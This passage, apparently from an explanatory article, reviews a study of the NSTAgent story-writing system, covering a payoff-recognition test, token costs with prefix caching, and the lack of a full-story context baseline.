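In a harder test, the model read the summary bit by bit and had to recognise when the payoff came. GPT-4.1-mini was right 69.8% of the time with the three-part entries and 58.0% with a prompt that only drew attention to the setup. In most of its remaining mistakes, it identified the payoff too early. A writing system with the same weakness might reveal what the key opens before the story has made the reader curious.

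### The cost of a long story

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word story costs about $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with a rolling summary. A 10,000-word story costs $0.17 and $0.19, respectively. These are off-peak prices, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak rates that are twice as high.

NSTAgent takes 7.5 million tokens of input for a 100,000-word story, more than three times as many as the summary method, because it sends the outline and the record again at every turn within a chapter. But the summary method generates more text, 1.7 million tokens compared with 0.95 million, because the model rewrites the whole summary after each chapter.

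NSTAgent's repeated input is cheap because of prefix caching. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation and charge less. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a million input tokens cost $0.007 from the cache and $0.22 otherwise. The record doesn't change until the end of a chapter, so most turns can reuse the beginning of the previous one, and about 60% of NSTAgent's input came from the cache:

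```
Input from the cache:   4.50 million × $0.007 = $0.03
Other input:            3.00 million × $0.22  = $0.66
Output:                 0.95 million × $0.66  = $0.63
Total                                           $1.32
```

Without caching, the same story would cost $2.28. The list of past events also keeps growing, because NSTAgent never removes any.

The study has no baseline in which the model receives the whole story so far. A story of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, which would fit in the context window of either base model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's window holds one million tokens, and the other model's holds 1,050,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*.

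This baseline would probably also be cheaper. Over forty chapters, the model would reread about 2.6 million tokens, about a third of NSTAgent's input. Even with two attempts at every chapter, the total would be about 5.2 million. Each new chapter would be added to the end of unchanged text, so most of the input could come from the cache.

Tests of memory for chatbots and AI agents suggest that the full text could be hard to beat. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), the full history did at least as well as the best memory system over short periods, but over longer ones the winner depended on the judge. In *ZenBrain* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 4.5 percentage points more questions correctly with the full history of about 106,000 tokens than with a few retrieved memories, though it needed about 110 times as much input. NSTAgent doesn't save input in this way at 100,000 words, so it is worth using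 at that length only if its record makes a novel more consistent than rereading the whole text would.
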